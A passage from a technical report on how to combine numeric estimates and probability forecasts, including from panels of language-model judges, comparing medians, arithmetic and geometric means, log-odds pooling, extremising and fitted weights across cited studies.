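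The last case is a reader survey that asked for the distance from Paris to Moscow, which is 2,486 km. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports nearly 7,000 answers and uses the geometric mean to combine different people's answers because some were extreme. A single respondent was typically off by 918 km, and the combined answer of a random pair by 714 km. Larger groups did better still, but all the respondents together did worse than the typical group of 100.

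The post attributes this to bad luck, which is unlikely because chance errors almost vanish in a crowd of that size. A shared tendency to guess wrong in one direction is a more likely cause, because some groups of 100 will land nearer the truth when their random error happens to offset the shared one. The post compares the rules for two guesses by the same person, but not for crowds. The arithmetic mean was off by 916 km and the geometric mean by 940 km, or by 845 km and 873 km with the most extreme answers removed.

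## What does research on combining forecasts recommend?

Forecasting research has mostly studied probabilities of yes-or-no events. Averaging people's probabilities on a logarithmic scale has usually been more accurate than averaging the percentages. The evidence is more mixed for language models' forecasts. For numeric forecasts, a plain or lightly trimmed average is hard to improve on. Only some of these findings apply to durations, costs and counts that differ by factors of ten.

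### Four ways to pool a probability

Earlier sections covered two of the rules, the median and the arithmetic mean. Researchers call the arithmetic mean the *linear pool* when they apply it to probabilities. The *logarithmic pool* averages the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiates the averages, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no event, this gives the same answer as the geometric mean of the odds.

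*Extremising* is a further step that pushes a pooled forecast away from 50%. The usual formula raises the pooled odds to a power, a:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a

Multiplying a forecast's log odds by a factor a makes the forecast more extreme if a is above 1 and pulls it back towards 50% if a is below 1.

Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an event at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. Their odds are 1:99, 1:19, 1:9, 1:4 and 1:1. The product of the second numbers is 67,716, and its fifth root is 9.25, so the geometric mean of the odds is 1:9.25, which is a probability of 9.8%.

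| Rule | Pooled forecast | Extremised, a = 1.5 | Extremised, a = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17.2% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Median | 10.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The linear pool gives the highest estimate because the forecast of 50% dominates it. But the choice of *a* matters more than the choice of rule.

The geometric mean of odds also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose the five forecasters learn something that triples everyone's odds. The geometric mean gives 24.5% whether they update before or after pooling, while the linear pool gives 31.9% in one order and 38.4% in the other.

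### Why a pooled forecast is often too cautious

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, attribute the problem partly to the limits of the probability scale. If the right forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be too high by at most one percentage point but too low by 99. Suppose one forecaster's odds are ten times too high and another's ten times too low. Their probabilities are 99.9% and 90.8%, which average 95.4%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 99%, so averaging log odds removes this distortion. Taking the median of a large group also removes it.

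The other cause, which affects every rule in the table, is that forecasters sensibly move towards 50% when they know they are missing some evidence. If five people each say 60% on the strength of different evidence, someone who had all of it could be much more confident. Baron and colleagues model this by assuming that forecasters multiply their log odds by some number c below 1. Raising the pooled odds to the power 1/c reverses the effect. For example, a forecaster whose evidence justifies 80%, or odds of 4:1, might halve the log odds and report 2:1, or 67%. Squaring those odds restores the 80%.

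The argument works only if forecasters have different evidence and make suitably modest forecasts from it. Baron and colleagues were surprised that the best power in their own data was above 1, and they later found cases where it was below 1. They presume that the forecasts in those cases were much too extreme to begin with.

### How the rules did on people's forecasts

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compares pooling rules on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The rule it proposes takes the geometric mean of the odds and raises it to a single power, fitted to the data, to make the forecast more extreme. This rule beat several widely used alternatives. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post about the study, lists the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and a more elaborate version of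 the linear pool among the rules it beat.

The measure was the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

According to the forum post, the best power was somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. For the five forecasts above, a power of 1.161 gives 7% and a power of 3.921 gives 0.016%, or about one chance in 6,000. Having only one extra parameter may keep the rule from overfitting, but a team that borrows the wrong power could still get poor results.

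That can happen on real questions. The table shows average Brier scores for 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, both with every forecaster weighted equally and with more weight on recent forecasts.

| Rule | Equal weights | More weight on recent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |
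| Geometric mean of odds, a = 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the median and the arithmetic mean in both columns, but changing the weights improved every rule by more than the gap between any two rules. Extremising with a power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and did worse on a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. On recent questions, a power of 1.5 did better than no extremising. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident in the site's early years and later became well calibrated, so a power that suited the early questions was too high for the later ones.

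*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tests a formula that sets the amount of extremising from the number of forecasters instead of fitting the power to past results. It finds that the formula did quite well on Metaculus questions.

With equal weights, the geometric mean of the raw probabilities, without rescaling, scored 0.128 on the same 847 questions, slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. It always gives a lower probability than the geometric mean of odds, and Metaculus users tended to overestimate the chance of a yes. As with the human crowds in the previous section, a rule can score better because its bias happens to offset the forecasters' bias.

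### How the rules did on language models' forecasts

In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether two weaker language models can together match a stronger one. They used forecasts from 30 rounds of ForecastBench between July 2024 and June 2026. This benchmark collects models' forecasts of real events and scores them once the outcomes are known.

Peng and colleagues arranged 70 models into 16 overlapping groups, so that all the models in a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. They split each group's questions into a training half and a test half. In each group, they used the model with the best Brier score on the test half as the benchmark and combined every pair of the remaining models, 1,121 pairs in all. For some rules, they fitted a weight for each model on the training half.

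| Rule | Groups in which some pair matched the benchmark | Pairs that matched the benchmark | Pairs that did at least as well as both their members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Log-odds pool, fitted weights | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Harmonic mean | 8 of 16 | 4.1% | 58.7% |

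The column for groups overstates how well every rule performs, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of many pairs. The share of pairs is a better guide for a team that can't do that. With equal weights, only about one pair in 20 matched the strongest model, though about two thirds did at least as well as both of their own members. The arithmetic mean was slightly ahead of the geometric mean of odds on both measures. But when Peng and colleagues counted pairs that came within 5% of the benchmark's score, the geometric mean was ahead, with 33.5% of pairs against 30.8%. These equal-weight results give little reason to prefer either scale.

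The fitted linear pool may have its large advantage because its weights don't have to add up to 1. In one group of nine models, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a weight of 0.45 and Mistral Large with a weight of 0.23. If both models forecast 60%, the pool gives 41%. The fitted log-odds pool for the same pair, with weights of 0.40 and 0.41, gives 58%. The log-odds pool can move a forecast towards 50% or away from it, but when both models forecast more than 50%, it never gives less than 50%.

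Unlike the log-odds pool, the linear pool can correct models that answer yes too often, which probably accounts for much of the difference. In that group, 27 of the 28 pairs matched the benchmark with the linear pool, but only two did with the log-odds pool. The linear pool's gains were most noticeable in five groups where the best pair's weights totaled 0.66 to 0.79. In seven other groups the weights totaled 0.99 to 1.06, which is close to an ordinary weighted average.

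Correcting a bias does not require a second model, so Peng and colleagues also recalibrated each weaker model on its own, using a formula that can shift its forecasts up or down as well as stretch them. The best recalibrated model matched the benchmark in seven of the 16 groups but matched the best pair in only two. Pooling therefore seems to do more than correct bias.

The choice of models had less effect than one might expect. When combined with the fitted linear pool, 730 pairs came within 5% of the benchmark, and 407 of those pairs contained no model that did so on its own. Adding more models didn't help much either. The fitted linear pool matched the benchmark in 11 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

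Combining a strong forecaster with a weaker one can also be more accurate than using the strong one alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tested an AI forecasting system on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, where people trade on the outcomes of events. The system was slightly less accurate than the market's consensus, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the consensus alone, so the system must have made some errors that the market did not.

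### Fitted weights and trimmed averages

Fitted weights worked well in Peng and colleagues' study, but a long line of research on numeric forecasts has found that a plain average often does as well as a carefully weighted one. This is because weighting improves accuracy only slightly when the weights are good and can reduce it a lot when they are bad.

Suppose two judges have independent log errors with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.6 OOM. Equal weights give a pooled error of 0.36 OOM. The best weights, 69% on the better judge and 31% on the other, give 0.33. If the team has too few test items and mistakes the worse judge for the better one, the swapped weights give 0.43, which is worse than using the better judge alone. Peng and colleagues had more than 500 questions for fitting two weights, far more than most teams will have for their judges' estimates of durations or costs.

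Even plain averages can do well. *Combining forecasts* (2001), a chapter in a forecasting handbook, reports that under ideal conditions a combined forecast was sometimes more accurate than its most accurate component. Graefe, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *Combining forecasts*, tested averaging on the six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2012. Averaging reduced error both within and across four kinds of forecast: polls, expert judgement, statistical models and a betting market.

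Jose and Winkler, in *Simple robust averages of forecasts* (2008), found that trimmed and winsorised means of business and economic forecasts were slightly more accurate than the plain mean and made large errors less likely. They suggest trimming 10% to 30% of the forecasts or winsorising 15% to 45%, and doing more of either when the forecasters disagree more. They found too little difference between the two methods to prefer one. Forecasts of economic growth or sales rarely differ by a factor of ten, so a panel of AI judges could benefit more from trimming, provided that the team averages the remaining estimates in log space.

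### When judges give ranges instead of single numbers

A judge can also give a whole distribution, such as a median and a range that should contain the answer 80% of the time. There are two natural ways to average distributions. *Averaging probabilities* takes each possible duration and averages the judges' probabilities that the task will take less time than that. *Averaging quantiles* takes each percentile and averages the durations that the judges assign to it. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the usual method is the linear pool, which averages probabilities.

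Suppose judge A's median is 100 minutes and judge B's is 10,000, and both give log-normal distributions with a spread of 0.3 OOM.

| Distribution, in minutes | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 41 | 100 | 242 |
| Judge B | 4,130 | 10,000 | 24,200 |
| Averaged probabilities | 56 | 1,000 | 17,900 |
| Averaged quantiles, raw minutes | 2,080 | 5,050 | 12,200 |
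| Averaged quantiles, logarithms | 410 | 1,000 | 2,420 |

Averaging probabilities keeps the judges' disagreement visible. The combined distribution has a wide range and two humps, one around each judge's median. Its own median, 1,000 minutes, falls in the gap between the humps, so it summarizes the distribution poorly. Averaging quantiles instead produces a single hump. Doing this on the logarithmic scale gives an 80% range of 410 to 2,420 minutes, which doesn't overlap with either judge's own range.

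*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that the two averages have the same mean, but that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution. Averaging quantiles also did better on professional forecasters' predictions of US growth and inflation. But economists forecasting next year's inflation mostly look at the same figures, differ by a point or two, and give overlapping ranges. A narrow pooled range is hard to defend when AI judges' ranges don't overlap at all.

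How to combine the judges' ranges depends on why the judges disagree. If one judge is right and nobody knows which, the team should average the probabilities, for the same reason it would use the arithmetic mean for single estimates. If the judges are making noisy measurements of the same thing, averaging quantiles in log space makes more sense. But under that assumption, judges whose ranges are a factor of 17 apart at their nearest ends have badly underestimated their own uncertainty, and the pooled range will also be too narrow.

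Hora, Fransen and colleagues proposed a third method in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013). It takes the median of the judges' probabilities at each possible duration, instead of their average. If a third judge C has a median of 200 minutes and the same spread as the others, the result is judge C's distribution, however extreme judge B is. The result is also the same whether durations are in minutes or logarithms, because the median depends only on the order of the values. But with only two judges, the method is the same as averaging probabilities.

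### What carries over to durations and counts

The case for pooling in log space carries over to order-of-magnitude estimates best from small probabilities. A small probability almost equals its odds, so its logarithm almost equals its log odds. In base 10, a probability of 1% has a logarithm of −2 and log odds of −1.996, while a probability of 50% has a logarithm of −0.30 and log odds of 0.

If the five forecasts in the first example were ten times smaller, the geometric mean of the odds would be 0.878% and the geometric mean of the probabilities 0.871%, compared with 1.72% for the linear pool. A small probability behaves much like a count or a duration, since it can't go below zero and has plenty of room to grow. But many questions in forecasting tournaments have probabilities nearer 50%, and the success of log odds on those questions is weaker evidence about how to combine durations.

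The argument about new evidence doesn't apply to estimates of duration. If a team learns that every duration should be three times as long, it can triple the estimates before or after pooling them and get the same result with the arithmetic mean, the median or the geometric mean.

Extremising is harder to transfer because a duration has no equivalent of 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, propose pushing the pooled forecast away from the average outcome over all similar questions. This changes the advice for probabilities too. If it rains on 20% of days and the pooled forecast for tomorrow is 30%, extremising should raise the forecast, even though the usual formula would lower it. For any numeric forecast, their rule is

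extremised forecast = pivot + α × (pooled forecast − pivot)

where the pivot is the average outcome and α is above 1. For AI judges, a team would presumably apply this to logarithms. Suppose a team's tasks have a geometric mean of 100 minutes, the judges' pooled estimate for a new task is 1,000, and α is 1.3. The extremised estimate is about 2,000 minutes. With a pivot of 10,000 minutes, the same pooled estimate would become about 500.

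Satopää and Ungar simulated five forecasters who each had between 12% and 20% of all the information about the outcome. In one version none of their information overlapped, and in the other most of it did. The table gives the average squared error.

| Rule | Separate information | Mostly shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Best single forecaster | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Median | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.72 | 0.83 |
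| Weighted average, fitted weights | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Weighted average, extremised | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Best possible rule | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The fitted α was 5.0 when the forecasters had separate information and 1.3 when they shared most of it. AI judges that read the same prompt and were trained on much the same text are probably closer to the second case, where extremising hardly helped.

Jayles and colleagues derived a correction for human crowds that divides the median log estimate by 0.9. This is also a form of extremising, with an α of 1.11. Its pivot is one unit, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the correction changes when the team switches from hours to minutes. Using the typical length of the team's own tasks as the pivot would remove this problem, because the pivot would be converted to the new unit along with the estimates.

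Some panels need an α below 1. The simulated forecasters stayed near the average when they knew little, but AI judges may instead scatter widely around the truth. If true task lengths have a spread of 1 OOM and the pooled estimate has independent errors with the same spread, the best α under squared log error is 1² ÷ (1² + 1²), or 0.5. With a pivot of 100 minutes, this α reduces a pooled estimate of 10,000 minutes to 1,000.

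## What have experiments with language models found?

When language models estimate quantities with no upper limit, the median has so far been a safer rule than the arithmetic mean or majority vote. It does far better than both when a model gives wild answers, but the rules perform similarly with stronger models whose answers roughly agree. Few of these experiments include the geometric mean. Several use majority vote as the baseline because it works well on questions with one exact answer.

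### Majority vote on exact answers

A language model normally answers by *greedy decoding*, which means picking the most probable next word at every step, or by sampling a single response. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a form of majority vote instead. Self-consistency has three steps:

1. Give the model the question, after a few worked examples that reason step by step.
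2. Sample many responses, with enough randomness that the reasoning differs from one to the next.
3. Take the final answer from each response, ignore the reasoning, and return the most frequent answer.

In one worked example, the question is how much a woman earns by selling the eggs she doesn't use. Two of the three responses reach $18 by different routes and the third makes a mistake, so the majority vote returns $18. The method relies on correct reasoning usually leading to the same answer and mistakes leading to different ones. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, a Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

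Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, though it could in principle extend to other questions if someone defined when two responses agree. Estimates have no such set. Two sensible lines of reasoning about how many marbles fill a cup might end at 71 and 81, and a vote would count those as disagreeing just as much as 71 and 73,384.

### Why votes fail on estimates

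Chuang and colleagues, whose experiment with marbles, coins and sweets came up earlier, asked Mixtral 8x7B how many marbles fill a one-cup measure. The model gave 30 different answers in 30 samples, ranging from 0 to 73,384. When several answers tie for most frequent, their voting rule picks one at random, so here the vote was no better than a single sample. The median of the 30 answers was 81, and the true number was 62.

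Choosing the most common answer can give a bad estimate when most of the numerical answers differ slightly. In one experiment, Mistral 7B was asked to predict Tesla's revenue for the first quarter of 2024, after being told that the figure a year earlier was $23.3 billion. Nine of the 30 responses treated the question as unanswerable and gave 0. The actual estimates differed slightly from one another, so 0 was the most common answer. The true figure was $21.3 billion, and the response closest to the median was $25.7 billion. The nine zeros would also have made the geometric mean zero.

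Round numbers can win a vote in a similar way. Suppose nine samples estimate that a task takes 420, 460, 510, 580, 620, 740, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,000 minutes. The vote gives 1,000 because the samples near 1,000 rounded their answers and the others didn't. Two thirds of the samples are lower than that, and the median is 620.

A practical compromise is to choose the rule by the type of answer. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026), a study of how crowds of language models predict future events, uses a majority vote for categorical answers and the median for numerical ones.

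### Thirty samples from each of ten models

The largest comparison of median, vote and mean on language models' estimates is also by Chuang and colleagues. They drew 30 samples per question from each model and took the median, the majority vote and the arithmetic mean. They also recorded the model's greedy answer. There were three sets of questions:

- 15 questions about how many marbles, M&M's or quarters fill five containers, such as a shot glass. The researchers filled each container by hand three times and used the median count as the truth.
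- 15 questions about quantities in 2024, such as car sales, each of which included an earlier figure.
- 51 questions about Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C., each of which included the results since 1976.

The table shows the average normalised error on the container questions for four of the ten models and for a group of university students.

| Who answered | Median | Majority vote | Arithmetic mean | Greedy decoding |
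|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 26.6 | 1,155 | 10,005 | 1,593 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 4,556 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | not applicable |

The median had the lowest error for all ten models and for the students. For Llama 2 70B, its error was thousands of times lower than the arithmetic mean's, but very few answers may account for that gap. A single sample about two million times too high, on one of the 15 questions, would be enough to produce the arithmetic mean's average error of 4,556. For GPT-4, the differences between the rules were small, about the size of the standard errors or less.

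The scores are less useful for judging how good the estimates were. Answering zero to every question would score 1.00, the same as GPT-4's median, and only five of the ten models had better medians. But normalised error penalises high answers more than low ones, so GPT-4's estimates may have been no worse than Llama 2 70B's on a logarithmic scale.

The metric also exaggerates the arithmetic mean's disadvantage, because the mean tends to be the highest of these averages when a few answers are enormous. But with errors in the thousands, the mean would do worse on log error too.

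On the questions about 2024, the median scored between 0.08 and 0.10 for seven of the nine models tested. Repeating the earlier figure given in each question would have scored about 0.085, which is similar. The median helped mainly by ignoring occasional absurd answers. Llama 2 13B, for example, scored 0.09 with the median, 7.53 with the vote and 4,636 with the mean.

The rules nearly tied on the election questions, where the answers have an upper limit. To two decimal places, the arithmetic mean had a lower error than the median for three models, the median had a lower error for two, and the two rules tied for the other five. The models sometimes gave answers above the limit, and for Llama 2 7B the arithmetic mean put Harris above 100% in several states.

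The results also suggest that the median needs fewer samples than a majority vote. On the 2024 and election questions, the median of five samples was more accurate than a majority vote of 30 samples.

It is less clear why the median did so well. Chuang and colleagues found no consistent link between the skewness of the answers and the median's advantage over majority vote. But skewness mainly hurts the arithmetic mean, so their result doesn't rule out the simple explanation that the mean failed because it gives wild answers too much influence.

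The experiment did not include the geometric mean, and all ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably give fewer wild answers. Repeated sampling may also help less than these results suggest. When Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 14 open-weight models the container questions, the geometric mean of 30 samples typically improved on a single sample by only 2.1%. The next section explains why.

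### Several models or several samples?

A team can get more estimates by sampling one model repeatedly or by asking several models. Talebirad and colleagues compared the two approaches by having GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL 72B and Llama 3.2 11B estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of Amazon products from photographs, with 100 photographs of each kind. For the two kinds of weight, they sampled each model 15 times at each of five levels of randomness, which gave 225 answers per photograph from the three models together.

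One study ranked each combined answer by comparing its error with the errors of the individual answers. The median ranked better than the arithmetic mean in every setting. The best approach was to ask each of the three models once, with no randomness, and take the median. On average, this was closer to the truth than 68% of the individual answers.

Beating most individual answers is fairly easy. Any rule that returns a value between the lowest and highest answers will be at least as close to the truth as the worst of them. In the pricing experiment, each of the three models priced a product only once, so the median was bound to beat at least one of them. Ranks also ignore the size of errors, so they can't show whether the mean lost narrowly or by a factor of ten.

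Sampling a single model repeatedly improved its estimates only slightly, while combining the three models gave the lowest average error. In one example, two of the models tended to underestimate people's weights and the third tended to overestimate them, so the median was closer to the truth than any one model's estimates.

The prompts asked for only a number, and the software cut each response off at ten tokens (short pieces of text). Self-consistency depends on varied reasoning, which these responses had no room for, so repeated sampling might do better on tasks where models reason at length.

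Extra information improved the estimates more than extra samples did. When the models were given the product's title as well as its photograph, the average error of the median price estimate fell from 88% to 45%. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference to the weight estimates. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that the main uncertainty is what the product is, and that the title resolves it.

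### Stronger models on eight tasks

Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are much stronger than the models in the two previous experiments. They used only eight tasks. Five were Fermi problems, such as the cost of rebuilding the New York City subway from scratch, and three asked for a company's next share price or subscriber count, given several years of history but not the company's name. Each model answered each task 30 times, and a mixed panel had ten answers from each model.

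Their rule was the arithmetic mean. They don't report errors for the median, but those errors can be calculated from the medians and true values they list. The table compares the two rules for the mixed panel.

| Task | Error of the arithmetic mean | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 13% | 15% |
| Cost of rebuilding the subway | 72% | 11% |
| Restaurant spending per person | 6% | 0.1% |
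| Fuel a car uses in its lifetime | 42% | 17% |
| Units of blood donated per day | 16% | 2% |
| Share price, digital services company | 11% | 12% |
| Share price, online retailer | 15% | 20% |
| Subscribers to a streaming service | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The median was closer than the mean on five of the eight tasks, with an average error of about 10% against 22%. Much of that difference comes from the subway task. Without it, the average error is 9% for the median and 15% for the mean.

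The median did less well when all 30 answers came from one model. Across the 24 combinations of model and task, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth in 14 and the median in 9. The published medians are too heavily rounded to decide the last one. Every model tended to guess too low on the two share prices, and the arithmetic mean was usually a little higher than the median and therefore closer to the truth. The same thing happened in some of the human crowds described earlier, where people also underestimated.

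The choice of rule mattered most where the answers varied most. Gemini's 30 estimates for the subway had an arithmetic mean of $2.26 trillion and a median of $1.05 trillion, which are 5 and 2.3 times the dataset's true value of $450 billion. If the answers were log-normal, the ratio of the mean to the median implies a spread of 0.54 orders of magnitude, and the standard deviation implies 0.57. The closeness of these two figures suggests the answers were roughly log-normal, so the geometric mean was probably close to the median, at around $1 trillion.

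On some tasks no choice of average would have removed the error. Claude's 30 estimates of the online retailer's share price were off by an average of $41.63, and their arithmetic mean was off by the same amount. The two errors are equal only when all the estimates are on the same side of the truth. All 30 were too low, so any rule that returns a value between the lowest and highest estimate would also have been too low.

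Eight tasks are far too few to settle which rule is better, but they suggest that with strong models the median and the mean often differ by only a few percentage points, and that the median does better in the occasional case where the difference is large. Testing the geometric mean with similar models on hundreds of durations or counts would be more useful than comparing the median with the arithmetic mean again.

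### Do models know which of their answers to trust?

Giving more weight to a model's confident answers could help if its confidence predicted its accuracy, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model assigned to the whole response, adjusted for length. On GSM8K, this gave an accuracy of 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for the unweighted vote. The model assigned about the same probability to all its responses, right or wrong. Talebirad and colleagues also weighted answers by the model's probabilities and found no significant benefit.

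Brenne and Meske asked each model for a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. Gemini's ranges contained the true answer in only 23% to 87% of its responses, depending on the task. Wider ranges still tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

But these correlations combine all eight tasks, so they could mean only that models give wider ranges on harder questions, as the paper acknowledges. A weighting rule requires knowing which of several answers to the same question is most likely to be right, and a correlation across questions doesn't show that.

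### Scores between fixed limits

Many AI judges grade work instead of estimating quantities, and their scores are bounded. As with probabilities, the bounds limit how far one bad judge can move the arithmetic mean. With three judges scoring from 0 to 1, one judge can move it by at most a third of a point.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters for such scores in *DLawBench*, a benchmark that tests how well language models interview a client and write a legal memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the results against checklists, and each metric is roughly the share of items that a model satisfies. No judge grades a model from its own company. The benchmark takes the median when three judges give a score and the arithmetic mean when only two do.

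Researchers recalculated 168,383 three-judge scores using the mean instead of the median. The average change was between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on the metric, and the largest change was 0.333. For the two metrics that rely most on professional judgement, about half the scores changed by more than 0.05. These differences are small compared with those for durations, but they could change some rankings on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often 0.01 apart.

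The median and the mean differ most when a panel scores 1, 1 and 0, which gives a median of 1 and a mean of 0.67. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because it follows the majority, whereas no judge gave a score of 0.67. Their comparison shows how far apart the two rules are, but not which is closer to what a human expert would say.

The better rule depends on the loss function here too. Suppose the right score is 1 and each of three judges independently gives 1 with 80% probability and 0 otherwise. The median is wrong 10.4% of the time, so its average absolute error is 0.104, compared with 0.2 for the mean. The mean has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.093 compared with 0.104, because it is rarely wrong by a full point.

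The geometric mean has little advantage for scores like these. For 1, 1 and 0 it is 0, so a single judge can overrule the other two. It also gives inconsistent results if the team counts failures instead of passes. The same verdicts become 0, 0 and 1, and the geometric mean is again 0, so the work scores 0 for both passing and failing. When scores are close together, the geometric mean barely differs from the arithmetic mean (0.594 instead of 0.6 for scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7). Errors in scores aren't usually multiplicative, so there is no particular reason to average the scores' logarithms.

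Star ratings, like orders of magnitude, form an ordered scale. In *A Simple Ensemble Strategy for LLM Inference*, Niimi (2025) had Llama 3 8B read 1,000 restaurant reviews and predict each reviewer's rating from 1 to 5 stars. The median of five answers from the model had a root-mean-square error of 0.42 stars, compared with 0.56 for a single answer and 0.52 for a single answer from the larger Llama 3 70B. Niimi chose the median over majority vote because five votes can tie, for example with two for 1 star, two for 2 stars and one for 3. The paper doesn't test whether majority vote would have done worse.

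Probabilities also have fixed limits, but the geometric mean of the odds is a serious candidate for combining them. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested it on 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, that forecast yes-or-no questions from a prediction market without searching the internet. Douven ran the main comparison on 94 questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training data ended, because models may remember earlier outcomes. The table gives Brier scores for the ten models that ran in the cloud.

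| Rule | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.312 |
| Median | 0.343 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.360 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.378 |

The first three rank in the reverse of their order for human forecasts on Metaculus. Douven suggests that simple averaging captures more of the information in the models' forecasts than the median does.

Caution seems a more likely explanation. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which is better than any of the four rules scored. The arithmetic mean of all 15 models also did no better than chance at rating true statements above false ones. The forecasts therefore contained little information, and the models were badly overconfident. The arithmetic mean of probabilities is usually closer to 50% than the geometric mean of odds, which helps when forecasters are confident and wrong.

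A rule with fitted weights did better. Douven used 160 earlier questions to train a logistic regression, which combines the models' forecasts with a separate weight for each model. It scored 0.241 on the new questions, slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher probability from any of those nine lowered the combined forecast.

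## How much can any rule remove when the judges share an error?

The earlier calculations for small panels assumed that the judges' errors were independent, which made five judges look much better than one. When small open models answer Fermi problems, about nine tenths of the error variance is shared by every sample from the same model, and averaging the samples doesn't reduce that part. Judges from different companies share less of their error, but still a lot.

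### Three parts of one error

The log error of a single answer is the sum of three parts:

log error = overall bias + item-level error + residual

The *overall bias*, μ, is the model's average log error over all items. The item-level error is the model's average error on one item minus μ, and the residual is one sample's error minus the model's average error on that item. Suppose a model's estimates are 0.3 OOM too high on average over all items, but 1 OOM too high on average for the soup-can item. If one sample for that item is 1.2 OOM too high, its error is the sum of an overall bias of 0.3, an item-level error of 0.7 and a residual of 0.2.

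Every sample on the soup-can question has the same shared error of 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 in its base-10 logarithm. Adding a constant to every logarithm in a panel raises the mean, the median and the trimmed mean of the logarithms by that constant, so the panel's error is μ, plus the item-level error, plus the result of applying the rule to the residuals. The arithmetic mean of the raw estimates also keeps the shared error, because multiplying every estimate by ten multiplies their mean by ten.

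For the geometric mean of N samples, the expected squared log error over many items is

μ² + A + B ÷ N

where A is the variance of the item-level error from item to item and B is the average variance of the samples around their own item's mean. The cross terms vanish because the item-level errors average zero over the items and the residuals average zero on each item. Only the last term depends on the number of judges. For the median, the variance of a median replaces B ÷ N.

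Rules that use information from other items can change the first two terms. For example, a rule can divide a crowd's median log estimate by 0.9 or push estimates away from a typical value.

### The effective number of judges

The item-level share of the variance is

ρ = A ÷ (A + B)

which is also the correlation between the errors of two samples from the same model over the items. The *effective number of judges* is the number of fully independent judges whose average would have the same error variance as the panel:

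effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1 ÷ ρ, however large N gets. The formula leaves out the overall bias, so a panel with a high effective number can still be badly wrong.

If A is 5, B is 0.5 and μ is zero, then ρ is 0.91. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the same total variance of 5.5 were all residual.

| Samples | Expected squared error | Root-mean-square error, OOM | Effective number | Root-mean-square error if all residual, OOM |
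|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.50 | 2.35 | 1.00 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 5.10 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 5.02 | 2.24 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.10 | 0 |

Thirty samples reduce the error from a factor of about 220 to about 170. If the errors were all residual, thirty samples would reduce it to a factor of 2.7. The choice between the geometric mean and the median hardly matters here, since their errors are 2.26 and 2.27 OOM with five samples and normal residuals. In a large panel with normal residuals, the arithmetic mean would be 0.58 OOM higher than the other two, which helps only on items where the shared error makes the judges' estimates too low.

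### Thirty samples from each of fifteen models

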